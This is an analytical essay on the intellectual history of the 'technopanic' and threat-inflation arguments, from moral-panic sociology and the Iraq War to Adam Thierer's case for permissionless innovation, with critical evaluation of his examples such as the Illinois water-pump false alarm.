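# Technopanic and threat inflation in the libertarian case against AI regulation

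## Before 2012: moral panics, inflated threats and precaution as separate ideas

A technopanic is a wave of exaggerated public alarm about a technology or its use. In American policy debates, the word is used mostly by a group of free-market writers led by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Since 2012 they have argued that fears of new technology usually rest on inflated threats, and that governments should therefore not restrict a technology until someone has shown that it does harm. They first made this argument about the internet and later used it to oppose AI safety laws.

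Three organisations recur in this history. The Mercatus Center is a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, where Thierer worked when he first set out the argument. The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington that later employed him. The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit in Utah that promotes emerging technologies, including AI, and opposes rules that its staff expect to slow them down.

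The libertarian case against AI regulation draws on three older ideas from separate fields. Sociologists of deviance developed the idea of moral panic, foreign policy scholars developed the idea of threat inflation, and the debate over precaution grew out of disputes over environmental and health regulation.

### Moral panic and technopanic

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm in which people treat some group or practice as a far greater threat to society than the evidence supports. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea by studying the uproar over the Mods and Rockers, youth groups whose disturbances at English seaside towns in 1964 filled the newspapers. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), he described how such panics usually unfold. People come to see a condition or a group as a threat to their values, and the mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops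 and politicians denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. Then the trouble fades from view, though it sometimes leads to new laws. The "folk devils" of the title are the people who get blamed.

In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this description into a checklist of five criteria: concern about some conduct, hostility towards those held responsible, broad consensus that the threat is real, disproportion between the alarm and the danger, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and fades quickly. Disproportion matters most, because the other four criteria would fit a justified public reaction to a real danger just as well.

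Disproportion is also the hardest item to establish. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, defended it with the case of LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year the journal *Science* published a report that the drug damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention. Goode judges disproportion by comparing cases, noting that alcohol in pregnancy does irrefutable harm to fetuses but caused little outrage, whereas the largely mythical "crack baby" caused a great deal. He says explicitly that a disproportionate reaction does not mean the thing feared is harmless.

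Critics had objected that nobody can measure fear against danger, and some added that the fear of LSD had been reasonable. Goode replied that these objections contradict each other, because if fear and danger cannot be compared, nobody can call the fear proportionate either. His reply is fair, but it does not provide a way to compare them. Several of the clues he offers, such as heated rhetoric and words like "epidemic" or "unprecedented", describe the tone of an alarm, and people use the same words about real epidemics. False stories are better evidence, and Goode had some about LSD to cite, some years after the event.

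David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, notes that researchers can count muggings or measure damage, but disputes over proportion often concern the size of a *potential* threat, which is much harder to measure. He also notes that "moral panic" is nearly always a label that outsiders apply, and that it expresses scepticism from the start. The sociologists who first used it were mostly writing about soft drugs, youth styles and minor delinquency, and they tended to sympathise with the deviants. Garland gives the example of the historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown and then set out to debunk fears of child pornography on the web. Jenkins found a substantial amount of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise public concern.

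In 2008 Alice Marwick, then a doctoral student at New York University, applied the idea of moral panic to computers in *To Catch a Predator?* and called such panics "technopanics". She compared the "cyberporn" scare of the mid-1990s with the alarm over sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network. In her account, technopanics focus on new media, treat young people's use of those media as a sickness, and lead to attempts to control either the young people or the companies that make the products. Her immediate target was the Deleting Online Predators Act, a bill that would have required schools and libraries to block social networking sites.

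Marwick wrote that both scares grew out of legitimate concerns and that the extent of the harm was not her main interest. She reviewed the evidence on predators and concluded that the media had based the alarm on a small number of sensational cases. But much of her objection was to the remedy. She argued that keeping teenagers off MySpace would do nothing to stop child abuse. That would be a good reason to reject the bill even if online predators had been common, so it is separate from the claim that the public had panicked, though later writers often conflated the two.

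Within weeks, Thierer called her essay a masterpiece in *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), a post on the libertarian blog Technology Liberation Front, and discussed it alongside the cyberporn episode. In 1995, *Time* magazine had run a cover story that relied on a bogus study and reported that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. Scholars debunked the study at once, but Congress still passed the Communications Decency Act. The courts later struck down the act's ban on "indecent" material.

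### Threat inflation

Foreign policy scholars had been studying a more deliberate kind of alarm, known as threat inflation. The political scientists A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, in a book they edited in 2009, defined it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Their main example was the Iraq War.

Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, had already proposed ways to tell inflation from ordinary caution. Officials inflate a threat, on his account, when they do any of the following:

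- make claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit as plausible;
- assert the worst case on one question after another, although the questions have little to do with each other;
- apply a laxer standard to alarming intelligence than to reassuring intelligence;
- argue in a circle, as when Saddam Hussein's hostility served as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons served as evidence of his hostility.

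Kaufmann found that the administration of George W. Bush had done all four, and he was puzzled that it worked. Many scholars expected the "marketplace of ideas" in his title to filter out such claims in a mature democracy, because officials must defend them in open debate against opposition parties, reporters and independent experts.

Part of Kaufmann's explanation is that the administration changed the question. Most experts had agreed that the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the region, so officials talked instead about whether anything could deter Hussein from attacking Americans. The other main part is secrecy. Only the White House has access to all the country's intelligence, and it can choose what to release. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war, the administration published part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq and held back forty caveats and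 dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the nuclear case were not meant for nuclear use. The dissents did not become public until July 2003, after the invasion, so critics could not cite them before the war. Much of the rest of the explanation is the prestige of the presidency in matters of national security. Kaufmann cites a count of the 393 sources quoted in two weeks of network news on Iraq early in 2003, of whom only 4 percent were Americans expressing scepticism.

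He wrote that one case cannot show whether Iraq was typical, and that authority in domestic policy is spread more widely, among Congress, the courts and sometimes parties, unions and churches. Other scholars rejected parts of his explanation. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann offered competing accounts of the same debate, and in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Cramer denied that either executive power or public fear after September 11 explained the outcome. It is about as well established as such claims can be that officials inflated the Iraqi threat, but it is less settled why the public debate failed to stop them.

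### Who raises the alarm, and what makes it excessive

Moral panic and threat inflation both describe alarm that exceeds the danger, but threat inflation implies a deliberate effort, while a moral panic can arise without anyone intending it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allowed for panics that elites engineer, panics that rise from popular anxiety, and panics that activists set off, in Marwick's summary, without intending to. Only the engineered kind closely resembles the selling of the Iraq War.

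Moral panics and threat inflation also benefit different groups. Garland says the mass media typically drive moral panics and gain the most from them, since outrage sells papers. Threat inflation benefits officials who want a policy and the interests that profit from it. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the economic argument that an expansive foreign policy spreads its costs thinly over the public and concentrates its benefits on a few groups, which then promote themselves by exaggerating threats.

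The sociologist of moral panics compares public alarm with a realistic appraisal of the harm, or with the public's indifference to something equally harmful. Kaufmann compares official claims with the judgment of disinterested experts. His test is harder for an accuser to meet because it allows for honest error. When disinterested experts disagree widely, a frightening claim can fall within the plausible range and still prove to be a false alarm, meaning that the feared harm turns out to be absent or trivial. Finding a false alarm in the historical record is therefore not enough to show threat inflation.

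Kaufmann's mechanism is hard to apply to technology because it depends on a government that holds the evidence and wants the public to be afraid. When a legislature considers rules for a commercial product, the unpublished evidence often belongs to the manufacturer, who would rather the public stayed calm.

### Precaution, resilience and permission

The precautionary principle is the view that a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved it. Under the weak version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible. Governments can still weigh the cost of those measures. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists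 issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest version forbids innovators to proceed until they have proved their product safe.

The standard objection to the strong form is that nobody can prove the absence of all harm and that bans also hurt people, such as patients who go without a medicine that a company never developed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that regulation creates risks too, so a strict precautionary rule would forbid regulation along with everything else. These objections have little force against the weak form, so the strength of a critic's case against precaution depends largely on which form the critic means.

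The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the critics an alternative. In work published in 1988, he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear by learning, adapting and recovering. He argued that nobody can foresee most dangers, and that money and effort spent on preventing the wrong ones are gone when the real one arrives. A society that allows trial and error accumulates knowledge and wealth that it can use to deal with whatever happens. Wildavsky still thought anticipation sensible where a risk is predictable and the remedy fairly safe, as with most vaccines. His case for trial and error also assumes that the errors are small enough that someone can still learn from them.

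"Permissionless innovation", which Thierer later adopted as a slogan for this outlook, began as a phrase among engineers. Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet's basic protocols, and others used it to describe a property of the network. The internet carries data regardless of their purpose, so a programmer can launch a new service without permission from the companies that own the wires. The web spread in this way. In 2006, as a Google executive, Cerf urged Congress to protect this arrangement with rules that would stop carriers from discriminating among services. As a policy slogan, the phrase instead means that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear.

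### From Iraq to the internet

Mercatus researchers Brito and Watkins were the first to link security studies to internet policy. Their paper *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011) adopted Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation and argued that the campaign for federal cybersecurity rules resembled the run-up to the Iraq War. In their account, officials and consultants warned of catastrophe, the evidence was classified or came from anonymous sources, and reporters repeated the warnings. Members of Congress then cited the press reports as grounds for legislation, much as Vice President Dick Cheney had cited a *New York Times* story based on a leak from his own administration.

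The paper is at its best when Brito and Watkins check particular claims. A widely cited commission report warned that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare such probes to trying doorknobs, which is not evidence of a break-in. In the bestselling book *Cyber War* (2010), the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake partly blamed a computer worm for the North American blackout of 2003. The official investigation had found that malicious software did not contribute and that the causes included overgrown trees touching power lines. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which three separate inquiries there had attributed to soot and dust on the insulators.

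Brito and Watkins also asked who stood to gain. They drew a parallel with the "missile gap" of the 1960 presidential campaign, when the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles and the CIA estimated that it had 50. They suspected that a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming in the same way. Defense contractors were opening cybersecurity divisions, and communities in 18 states were competing to host the military's new Cyber Command. One Louisiana city built an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat.

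Their recommendations were moderate. They wrote that cyber threats exist and that regulation might sometimes be appropriate. They conceded that hijacked home computers were arguably a market failure, because the owners do not bear the full cost of the attacks their machines carry out. They wanted the government to declassify its evidence and then weigh the costs and benefits of any rule, with the burden of proof on those who favoured regulation. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), said the topic was worth debating but the conclusions were incorrect.

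Brito and Watkins showed that the public evidence for a catastrophic cyberattack was thin, but not that the threat had been inflated. Under the definition they had adopted, threat inflation means alarm that exceeds a disinterested estimate of the danger, and they had no such estimate because the relevant information was secret. Their cautious wording, that the country "may be witnessing" a bout of threat inflation, fits the evidence better than their flat statement a few pages later that the official narrative had inflated the threat. Their parallel with Iraq is sound on secrecy, though, because intelligence agencies held the evidence in both cases, so Kaufmann's mechanism could operate. That mechanism is much harder to find in disputes over children's online safety or consumer privacy.

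Brito and Watkins also cited research on the Second World War, the attacks of September 11 and Hurricane Katrina to argue that people and institutions would probably recover from any likely cyberattack. They quoted Wildavsky's support for "the resilience that comes from passing many trials and learning from errors". Thierer was among the colleagues they thanked for comments on drafts. A year later, in Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012), he wrote that he had extended their analysis in a paper of his own, which covered technopanics as well as threat inflation.

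## 2012 to 2013: how Thierer joined the two ideas into one argument

Thierer's 2012 Mercatus working paper, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, combined moral panic and threat inflation in a single argument about internet policy. The *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* published the final version in 2013. On Technology Liberation Front, Thierer called the paper the culmination of all his work on technopanics.

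Thierer argues that people who want to restrict a technology appeal to fear and exaggerate the danger. The alarm then spreads through the press and politics, he says, and legislators restrict the technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. He would rely instead on education, experience and existing law.

### The fear appeal

In the final version, Thierer (2013) begins with a pattern of reasoning that he takes from Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument. A fear appeal, an argument that urges or opposes an action by pointing to a frightening outcome, has three parts:

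- here is a situation that frightens you;
- if you do a certain thing, that situation will come about;
- so you should not do it.

Thierer's worked example is the campaign against violent video games. Its supporters argue that playing violent games makes children behave aggressively later, so adults should keep the games from them. Thierer objects that researchers dispute whether the link exists, and that a correlation would not prove a cause. He adds that a violent child's upbringing or mental state may explain the violence better, and that children react differently to the same material. Even if some games affect some children, he argues, this does not justify a general ban, because parents can screen what their children play or talk to them about it.

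These questions are sensible, but they do not prove Thierer's claim that fear appeals are fallacies when they are not "based on outright myths". An argument is fallacious when its conclusion does not follow from its premises. Three of his objections are that the premises may be false or too sweeping, and only his point about alternatives concerns whether the conclusion follows. Walton himself held that fear appeals can be reasonable. For example, a sign warning skaters of thin ice has all three parts of the pattern and is good advice if the ice is thin.

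Thierer's best reply would be that a careful listener should raise his four objections to any fear appeal, whether or not it counts as a fallacy. That is true, but whether the objections hold depends on the evidence in each case. He concludes that most fears about new information technologies rest on fallacies and inflated threats. To support "most" he would need a representative set of cases, but he offers a selection that suits the argument.

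### Why the argument needs threat inflation

Thierer describes technopanics as fear appeals in the real world. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He adds that the effort to demonise a technology and then control it distinguishes a true panic.

Thierer's definition of a technopanic does not require the alarm to be excessive. An intense response to a technology that was killing people would meet it, and so would a campaign to control that technology. Goode and Ben-Yehuda had used disproportion to distinguish panics from justified alarm. Thierer instead introduces disproportion through threat inflation, which he calls the rhetorical device "most crucial to all technopanics".

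Thierer quotes Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation, which covers only elites, and then restates it more loosely as the use of frightening rhetoric to exaggerate the harm that a technology may do. His version can apply to any speaker, including a president, a blogger, a consumer group or a rival company.

Much of Thierer's evidence consists of overheated metaphors. Officials and commentators had warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" and a "cyber Katrina", and privacy advocates of a "privacy Chernobyl". Thierer answers that those disasters caused death and destruction on a scale that network attacks and data leaks do not. This is a fair comment on tone, but it can miss what the speaker meant. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian had compared personal data to toxic waste because a large leak would be impossible to clean up. Thierer replies that data breaches do not threaten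 life or health, which does not address Soghoian's point. Some fifty pages later, Thierer makes much the same point to argue that controls on information are futile, quoting the legal scholar David Friedman on how hard it is to keep track of information once it is out.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011, dozens of news stories reported that Russian hackers had destroyed a pump at a water utility near Springfield, Illinois. Thierer uses the episode as his main example of inflated fear about cybersecurity. Jim Langevin, a congressman from Rhode Island who was sponsoring a bill to expand regulation of private utilities, called the potential attack "a real wakeup call". In Walton's form, the argument for such a bill would run:

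- **Fearful situation:** foreign hackers have sabotaged an American water utility.
- **Conditional premise:** if Congress leaves security to the utilities, hackers will strike again.
- **Conclusion:** Congress should regulate the security of utilities.

The first premise was false. In *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, *Wired* reporter Kim Zetter (2011) traced the error to a remote login by Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the utility's control system. Mimlitz was on a family holiday in Russia in June 2011 when someone from the utility phoned and asked him to look at some data. He logged in from there, read the data and changed nothing.

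Five months later a pump burned out. A repairman who examined the logs found a Russian internet address next to Mimlitz's username, and the utility reported it to the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution. The information then reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, where state police and federal agencies pool intelligence. On 10 November the centre circulated a report that an intruder in Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump failed, although nobody had phoned Mimlitz to ask whether he had logged in from Russia.

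The report leaked a week later. By 18 November, Krebs on Security (2011) had reported that a Homeland Security official was playing the incident down. ICS-CERT (2011), the federal team that responds to attacks on industrial control systems, sent investigators, who found no sign of a compromise. An independent inspector found that the pump had failed because of physical and mechanical problems that developed over time. The Department of Homeland Security announced on 22 November that there was no evidence of an intrusion. Joe Weiss, the consultant who had publicised the leaked report, insisted in Control Global's *Illinois Water SCADA Incident* (2011) that he had only passed on the centre's explanation.

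A Senate investigation later found that the department had helped spread the false story. Zetter (2012) reports in *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’* that the department's intelligence office repeated the claims as fact in its own report and in a briefing to Congress and the intelligence agencies. The office never sent them a correction. Its officials told Senate investigators that they considered the report a success because it had generated interest.

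These findings, which Thierer does not mention, support his claim that officials inflate threats. They also make the episode a poor example of a technopanic, because the people who spread the story were intelligence officials who were worried about Russia and did not object to the technology. The centre's original mistake looks like carelessness, whereas threat inflation in Thrall and Cramer's sense requires an attempt to raise concern. The intelligence office's report comes closer to threat inflation, since its officials defended it by saying that it had attracted attention.

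The false alarm did not settle whether hackers *could* sabotage a water utility, which a legislator also needed to know. The ICS-CERT newsletter that reported on the pump also listed industrial control products for which a company was selling ready-made attack code. In the working paper, Thierer summarized the fearful premise of the case for regulation as the claim that a cyberattack "could be" catastrophic. The 2013 version uses "will be", which is easier to rebut. Michael McConnell, the former intelligence director whom Thierer quotes in the article, had used "could" in his warning.

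### Cyberporn and MySpace

Two of Thierer's other cases concern children, and one of them is the cyberporn scare of 1995. He repeats Marwick's claim that Martin Rimm's discredited study found 83.5 percent of online images to be pornographic. The figure in *Time* covered only pictures in the Usenet discussion groups that stored images, which were a small part of the internet. Marwick and Thierer had repeated an exaggerated version of the number they were debunking. The correction helps their case, because Rimm's figure was even weaker evidence about the internet as a whole than they implied.

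During the MySpace scare, the House of Representatives passed the Deleting Online Predators Act in 2006 by 410 votes to 15, but the bill died in the Senate. Thierer argues that the fear behind it had almost no basis. He cites a 2002 study for the Justice Department, which estimated that only 115 of some 150,200 abductions, less than a tenth of one percent, were the kind parents fear most, in which a stranger takes a child far away.

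The kidnapping figure is a poor test of whether the fear was justified. MySpace began in 2003, so a study published in 2002 could not have measured its effects. The study also counted only kidnappings, but the fear, as Thierer himself summarizes it, was that predators could reach children through social networks and abuse them. An adult who met a teenager online and abused her near her home would not appear among the 115. Thierer has better evidence from the social media researcher danah boyd, who found that the myths about these sites bore no relation to the risks teenagers actually faced. Together, her work and Marwick's review give good reason to think the alarm was excessive.

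### Six causes and a cycle

Why do such fears spread? Thierer starts from the psychology of risk. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember or imagine it, so they worry more about shark attacks than about falling off ladders. He then lists six causes that he thinks matter particularly for information technology:

- **Generational differences.** Parents distrust media that their children enjoy and they do not understand.
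- **Nostalgia.** People remember the past as better than it was and are suspicious of the unfamiliar.
- **The market for bad news.** Frightening stories attract audiences and sell books.
- **Special interests.** Advocacy groups, vendors and rival companies gain money or influence from public alarm.
- **Elitism.** Academics and critics look down on technologies that the masses adopt before they do.
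- **The third-person effect.** People think that media influence others more than themselves, and so favour restrictions for other people's benefit.

Thierer discusses special interests in the most detail. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that Congress established, repeatedly claimed that online child pornography was a $20 billion business, but a *Wall Street Journal* columnist found that the center had no evidence for the figure. Vendors of age-verification software urged lawmakers to require it. Google encouraged antitrust action against Microsoft for years, and Microsoft later did the same to Google.

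A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The example of the $20 billion figure is persuasive because someone checked it. Thierer also quotes the economist Julian Simon, who observed that special interests warn of shortages of natural resources while nobody has an equal stake in persuading the public that the outlook is good. Even if that is true of natural resources, it does not apply to consumer technology, because a company that sells a device or runs a social network has a very large stake in persuading the public that its product is safe.

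Thierer grants that many advocacy groups are sincere, and he accuses companies as well as activists of fearmongering. But all six of his causes lead people to overestimate danger, and he lists none that would lead them to underestimate it. The list can help explain why a false alarm spread once someone has shown that it was false, but it cannot show that an alarm is false, since true warnings also attract readers and donations.

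Thierer borrows a "moral panic wheel" that the psychologist Christopher Ferguson drew for the dispute over video games to explain how the causes reinforce one another. Some researchers stake their reputations on finding harm, and funders prefer to pay for work on problems. The press reports the most negative results, and politicians respond to the public anxiety that the press has helped to create. He calls this a fear cycle and says participants may keep it going "either wittingly or unwittingly".

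Thierer is less sure why panics end. He suggests that new fears may crowd out old ones, the media may lose interest, or people may get used to the technology. He does not consider that an alarm may fade because somebody dealt with the problem, although he describes such a case. Mobile phone customers had complained of "bill shock", huge unexpected charges for texts and data. After federal regulators hinted at new rules, the phone companies agreed to warn customers before they exceeded their limits. Thierer concedes that the companies did not act entirely voluntarily. Treating every fear that faded as a false alarm would therefore mean counting cases where precautions worked as evidence that they were unnecessary.

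### From panic to law

Thierer believes that panics do four kinds of damage. They make people suspicious of one another, as when adults come to distrust any man near children. They weaken trust in institutions that have raised false alarms, distract the public from more serious dangers, and lead to calls for control over information. He regards the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which demands proof of safety in advance, as the logical extension of the panicked outlook to information technology.

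His own cases provide little evidence that panics lead to such laws:

| Alarm | What followed, by Thierer's account |
|---|---|
| Online pornography, 1995 | Congress passed the Communications Decency Act |
| Radio-frequency identification tags, early 2000s | State privacy bills, none of which passed |
| Gmail's scanning of email to target advertisements, 2004 | Calls for a ban, on which policymakers never acted |
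| Predators on MySpace, 2006 | A House bill that died in the Senate, and state limits on minors' access that never became law |
| Amazon's Kindle Fire tablet and its data collection, 2011 | Critical remarks at a hearing and a congressman's letter |

Only the Communications Decency Act passed, and the courts struck down part of it. Neither the act nor the House bill on social networks required developers to prove that a product was safe. The "danger" in the article's title was therefore a prediction. Thierer makes it with some caution, writing that the country "might be witnessing" the rise of such a principle. He could reply that several of these bills failed because critics opposed them, but he does not try to show that.

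Thierer's warning also fits Walton's pattern. He describes a frightening outcome, a society in which digital innovation would become "impossible", and argues that legislators will bring it about if they give in to panic, so they should refuse. This is a fear appeal, like the arguments he criticises, but it may be a reasonable one, depending on how much harm precautionary rules do in practice. In 2013 he supported his premise about that harm mainly with general reasoning and quotations from like-minded writers.

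### Four responses to risk

Thierer arranges the possible responses to a risky technology from the most restrictive to the least:

- **Prohibition** suppresses the technology through bans or censorship.
- **Anticipatory regulation** controls its uses in advance, for example through licences or restrictive default settings.
- **Resilience** prepares people for the risk through education, labelling, transparency and tools with which they can protect themselves.
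- **Adaptation** leaves people to learn from experience and to develop new habits and social norms.

Hammers injure and occasionally kill people, but societies rely on adaptation and expect people to use them responsibly. At the other extreme, Thierer accepts that governments are right to keep uranium out of most private hands. He thinks most real disputes are between anticipatory regulation and resilience, and he favours resilience in nearly all of them. For online child safety, he recommends teaching children to behave well and recognise trouble, along with filters and privacy settings for families that want them.

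Thierer illustrates resilience with playgrounds. Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian psychologist, argues that children need to encounter risks on climbing frames. Thierer quotes a newspaper account of studies in which children hurt in a fall before age nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers. The comparison suits dangers that resemble such falls, from which a child usually recovers and can try again.

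Regulation and resilience overlap in Thierer's list. He counts labelling and transparency as resilience, but a law that makes a company disclose something is also a regulation. He partly accepts this, writing that where regulation is necessary, disclosure rules should generally take priority over restrictive ones. Under his scheme, a legislator could defend a disclosure law far more easily than a licensing system.

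The article ends with a four-step test for proposed rules. Legislators should first define the problem and show harm or a market failure. They should then weigh the costs of acting, respect constitutional limits and ask whether existing law on contracts, fraud or harassment would be enough. Next they should look for less restrictive alternatives, such as education. If they still regulate, they should measure the results and let the rules expire unless someone can justify keeping them.

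Most of this is ordinary good practice that a supporter of regulation could accept, but the first step is a problem. Thierer asks for "evidence of clear harm or market failure" before a government restricts a technology, so a serious but unproven risk could be dismissed before anyone weighed it. A cost-benefit analysis would normally multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability, so a small chance of a great loss would still count. Thierer writes that society should try to foresee problems and address some of them in advance, but he gives no rule for deciding which ones.

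### What the combination adds, and what it assumes

Sociologists can describe a moral panic without accusing anybody of starting it. Thierer added the idea of threat inflation, in which someone exaggerates the danger and has a motive for doing so. He drew a remedy from Wildavsky's work on resilience. The combined argument is more useful in politics than any of its parts, because legislators can use it to decide whom to distrust and what to do instead.

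It also needs an independent estimate of the danger, which Brito and Watkins had lacked. Federal investigators supplied one for the Illinois pump, and other researchers discredited Rimm's study within weeks. Thierer has nothing comparable on privacy. He calls privacy "highly subjective" and objects that advocates have established no clear harm from the "creepiness" of targeted advertising. But if the value of privacy is subjective, he has no objective way to show that people worry about it too much.

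Thierer's best answer is that critics should bear the burden of proof, since no innovator can prove the absence of all harm. That is a respectable reason to reject a law when the evidence for it is weak. It does not show that the law's supporters have exaggerated, because an unproven harm may still turn out to be real.

Kaufmann's theory also depended on officials' control of secret evidence, and critics of Google or Facebook have no such control. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who welcomed the working paper, applied threat inflation in *How Fear Affects Policy* to the growth of the security state, where contractors and officials benefit from public fear of terrorism. The theory fits better there because governments hold much of the evidence. She also applied it to health fears about digital electricity meters, where no official controls the evidence.

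Thierer can reply that the fear cycle makes secrecy unnecessary, because alarm can spread in open debate when reporters, politicians and the public all have reasons to repeat it. This is plausible, but it weakens the accusation. If people spread alarm unwittingly, they may not have *attempted* to mislead anyone, and he has described only an ordinary moral panic. To show threat inflation in the original sense, he would need evidence in each case that someone exaggerated on purpose.

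Thierer concedes that some of the fears are justified. He writes that data breaches can do serious economic harm, that some cyberattacks have already happened and that more will follow. Even where the concerns are valid, he says, resilience is the better response. This makes his case against regulation more robust, but it also makes the diagnosis of panic much less important. If resilience is the right response to both real and imaginary dangers, a legislator mainly needs to know whether it works.

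### The cybersecurity and privacy examples since 2013

False alarms about cyberattacks have continued. At the end of 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had reached the electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The utility had actually detected connections to internet addresses on a government list, and Fortune (2017) explained that the Russian campaign was not the only user of those addresses. As in Illinois, officials had apparently passed on an incomplete account before investigators knew what had happened.

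Hackers have also carried out real attacks on essential services. In December 2015, they took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2021, criminals broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The attack did not hit the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution. The criminals had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

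Neither attack was a Pearl Harbor, and service soon resumed in both cases, much as Thierer would have expected given his faith in resilience. He had also argued in 2013 that panic was unwarranted because companies were already doing much to protect their systems. The Colonial attack is evidence against relying on those efforts, and the federal government responded with compulsory security rules for pipelines.

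The record on privacy is also mixed. Thierer argued that the Federal Trade Commission needed no new law because Google and Facebook had already promised, in settlements with the commission, to change their privacy practices. In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating its settlement. Existing law could punish a company severely, but the settlement had not prevented the violations.

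He had also suggested that Gmail might never have reached consumers if policymakers had acted on critics' fears about its scanning of messages for advertising. Google stopped using the contents of personal Gmail messages to target advertisements in 2017, and the service remained free. This shows that a free email service did not permanently depend on the practice critics had wanted to ban. But by 2017 Google was a much larger company with other data to draw on, so it may still have needed the scanning to launch Gmail in 2004.

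Thierer wrote that the 2011 fears about smartphone location tracking were "greatly overblown", partly because Apple and Google were not sharing the data with others. In a footnote, he acknowledged a journalist's point that there was no known reason for an iPhone to keep its entire location history in an unencrypted file. His argument concerned those two companies, but a trade in location data from phone apps also developed. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred the data broker X-Mode Social from selling records of people's visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics. The agency used its existing powers, as Thierer would have preferred, but acted only after the company had been selling location data for years.

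## 2014 to 2019: permissionless innovation and the record of past fears

Thierer's 2013 article diagnosed panics over information technology and compared ways of responding to risk. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer 2014) extended the argument to drones, smart cars, 3D printing and new technology in general, and added a rule that applies whether or not anyone has panicked. The Mercatus Center published the book in 2014 and a revised edition in 2016.

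### The burden of proof

Thierer thinks technology policy depends on "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release an invention. He describes two answers. One is the precautionary principle in its strongest form, which he widens so that developers must prove their invention harmless to existing laws, norms and traditions as well as to people. The other is permissionless innovation, which requires anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance to make "a compelling case" that it will seriously harm society.

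Almost nobody would defend such a broad version of precaution, and much American safety law falls between Thierer's two answers. A carmaker, for instance, can sell a new model without prior approval, but it must certify that the car meets federal standards, and regulators can order a recall.

Thierer's rule also combines three decisions that a legislator could make separately: whether people may use a technology while its safety is uncertain, who must produce the evidence, and how strong the evidence must be. Someone could agree that drones should be legal by default and still think moderate evidence of danger justifies regulating them. Thierer requires "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm", except for extreme threats to physical safety, which he considers very rare.

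In a law review article of the same year, *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*, Thierer complains that precaution makes innovation "guilty until proven innocent". Criminal courts require strong proof because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, but that judgement may not hold for products. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that when researchers in pure science cannot avoid both kinds of error, they should take more care not to assert effects that do not exist. Where human welfare is at stake, she gives priority to avoiding false denials of harm. But restrictions can hurt people too, so her distinction does not settle the burden of proof either.

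### Worst cases and best cases

Thierer's main argument for his rule is that if governments try to plan for every hypothetical worst case, many best cases will never come about. He relies on opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they choose one course over another. Legislators easily overlook the would-be customers of a service that never launched, because nobody can interview them.

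His leading example is the internet. The government once barred commercial use of the network, and after it lifted the ban in the early 1990s, web browsers, online shops and search engines soon followed. The ban clearly held back a lot of innovation, a loss that was hard to see at the time. But officials had imposed it to reserve a publicly funded research network for government business, not as a precaution against harm.

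The book also mentions an actual precautionary measure, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing its $99 home genetic test. The agency authorised one of the company's health reports in 2015 and a larger group in 2017. Customers went without those reports for several years, which is a real loss, but the order only delayed the product. Thierer's argument relies on losses from both delayed and blocked products, and the loss from a delay is usually much smaller.

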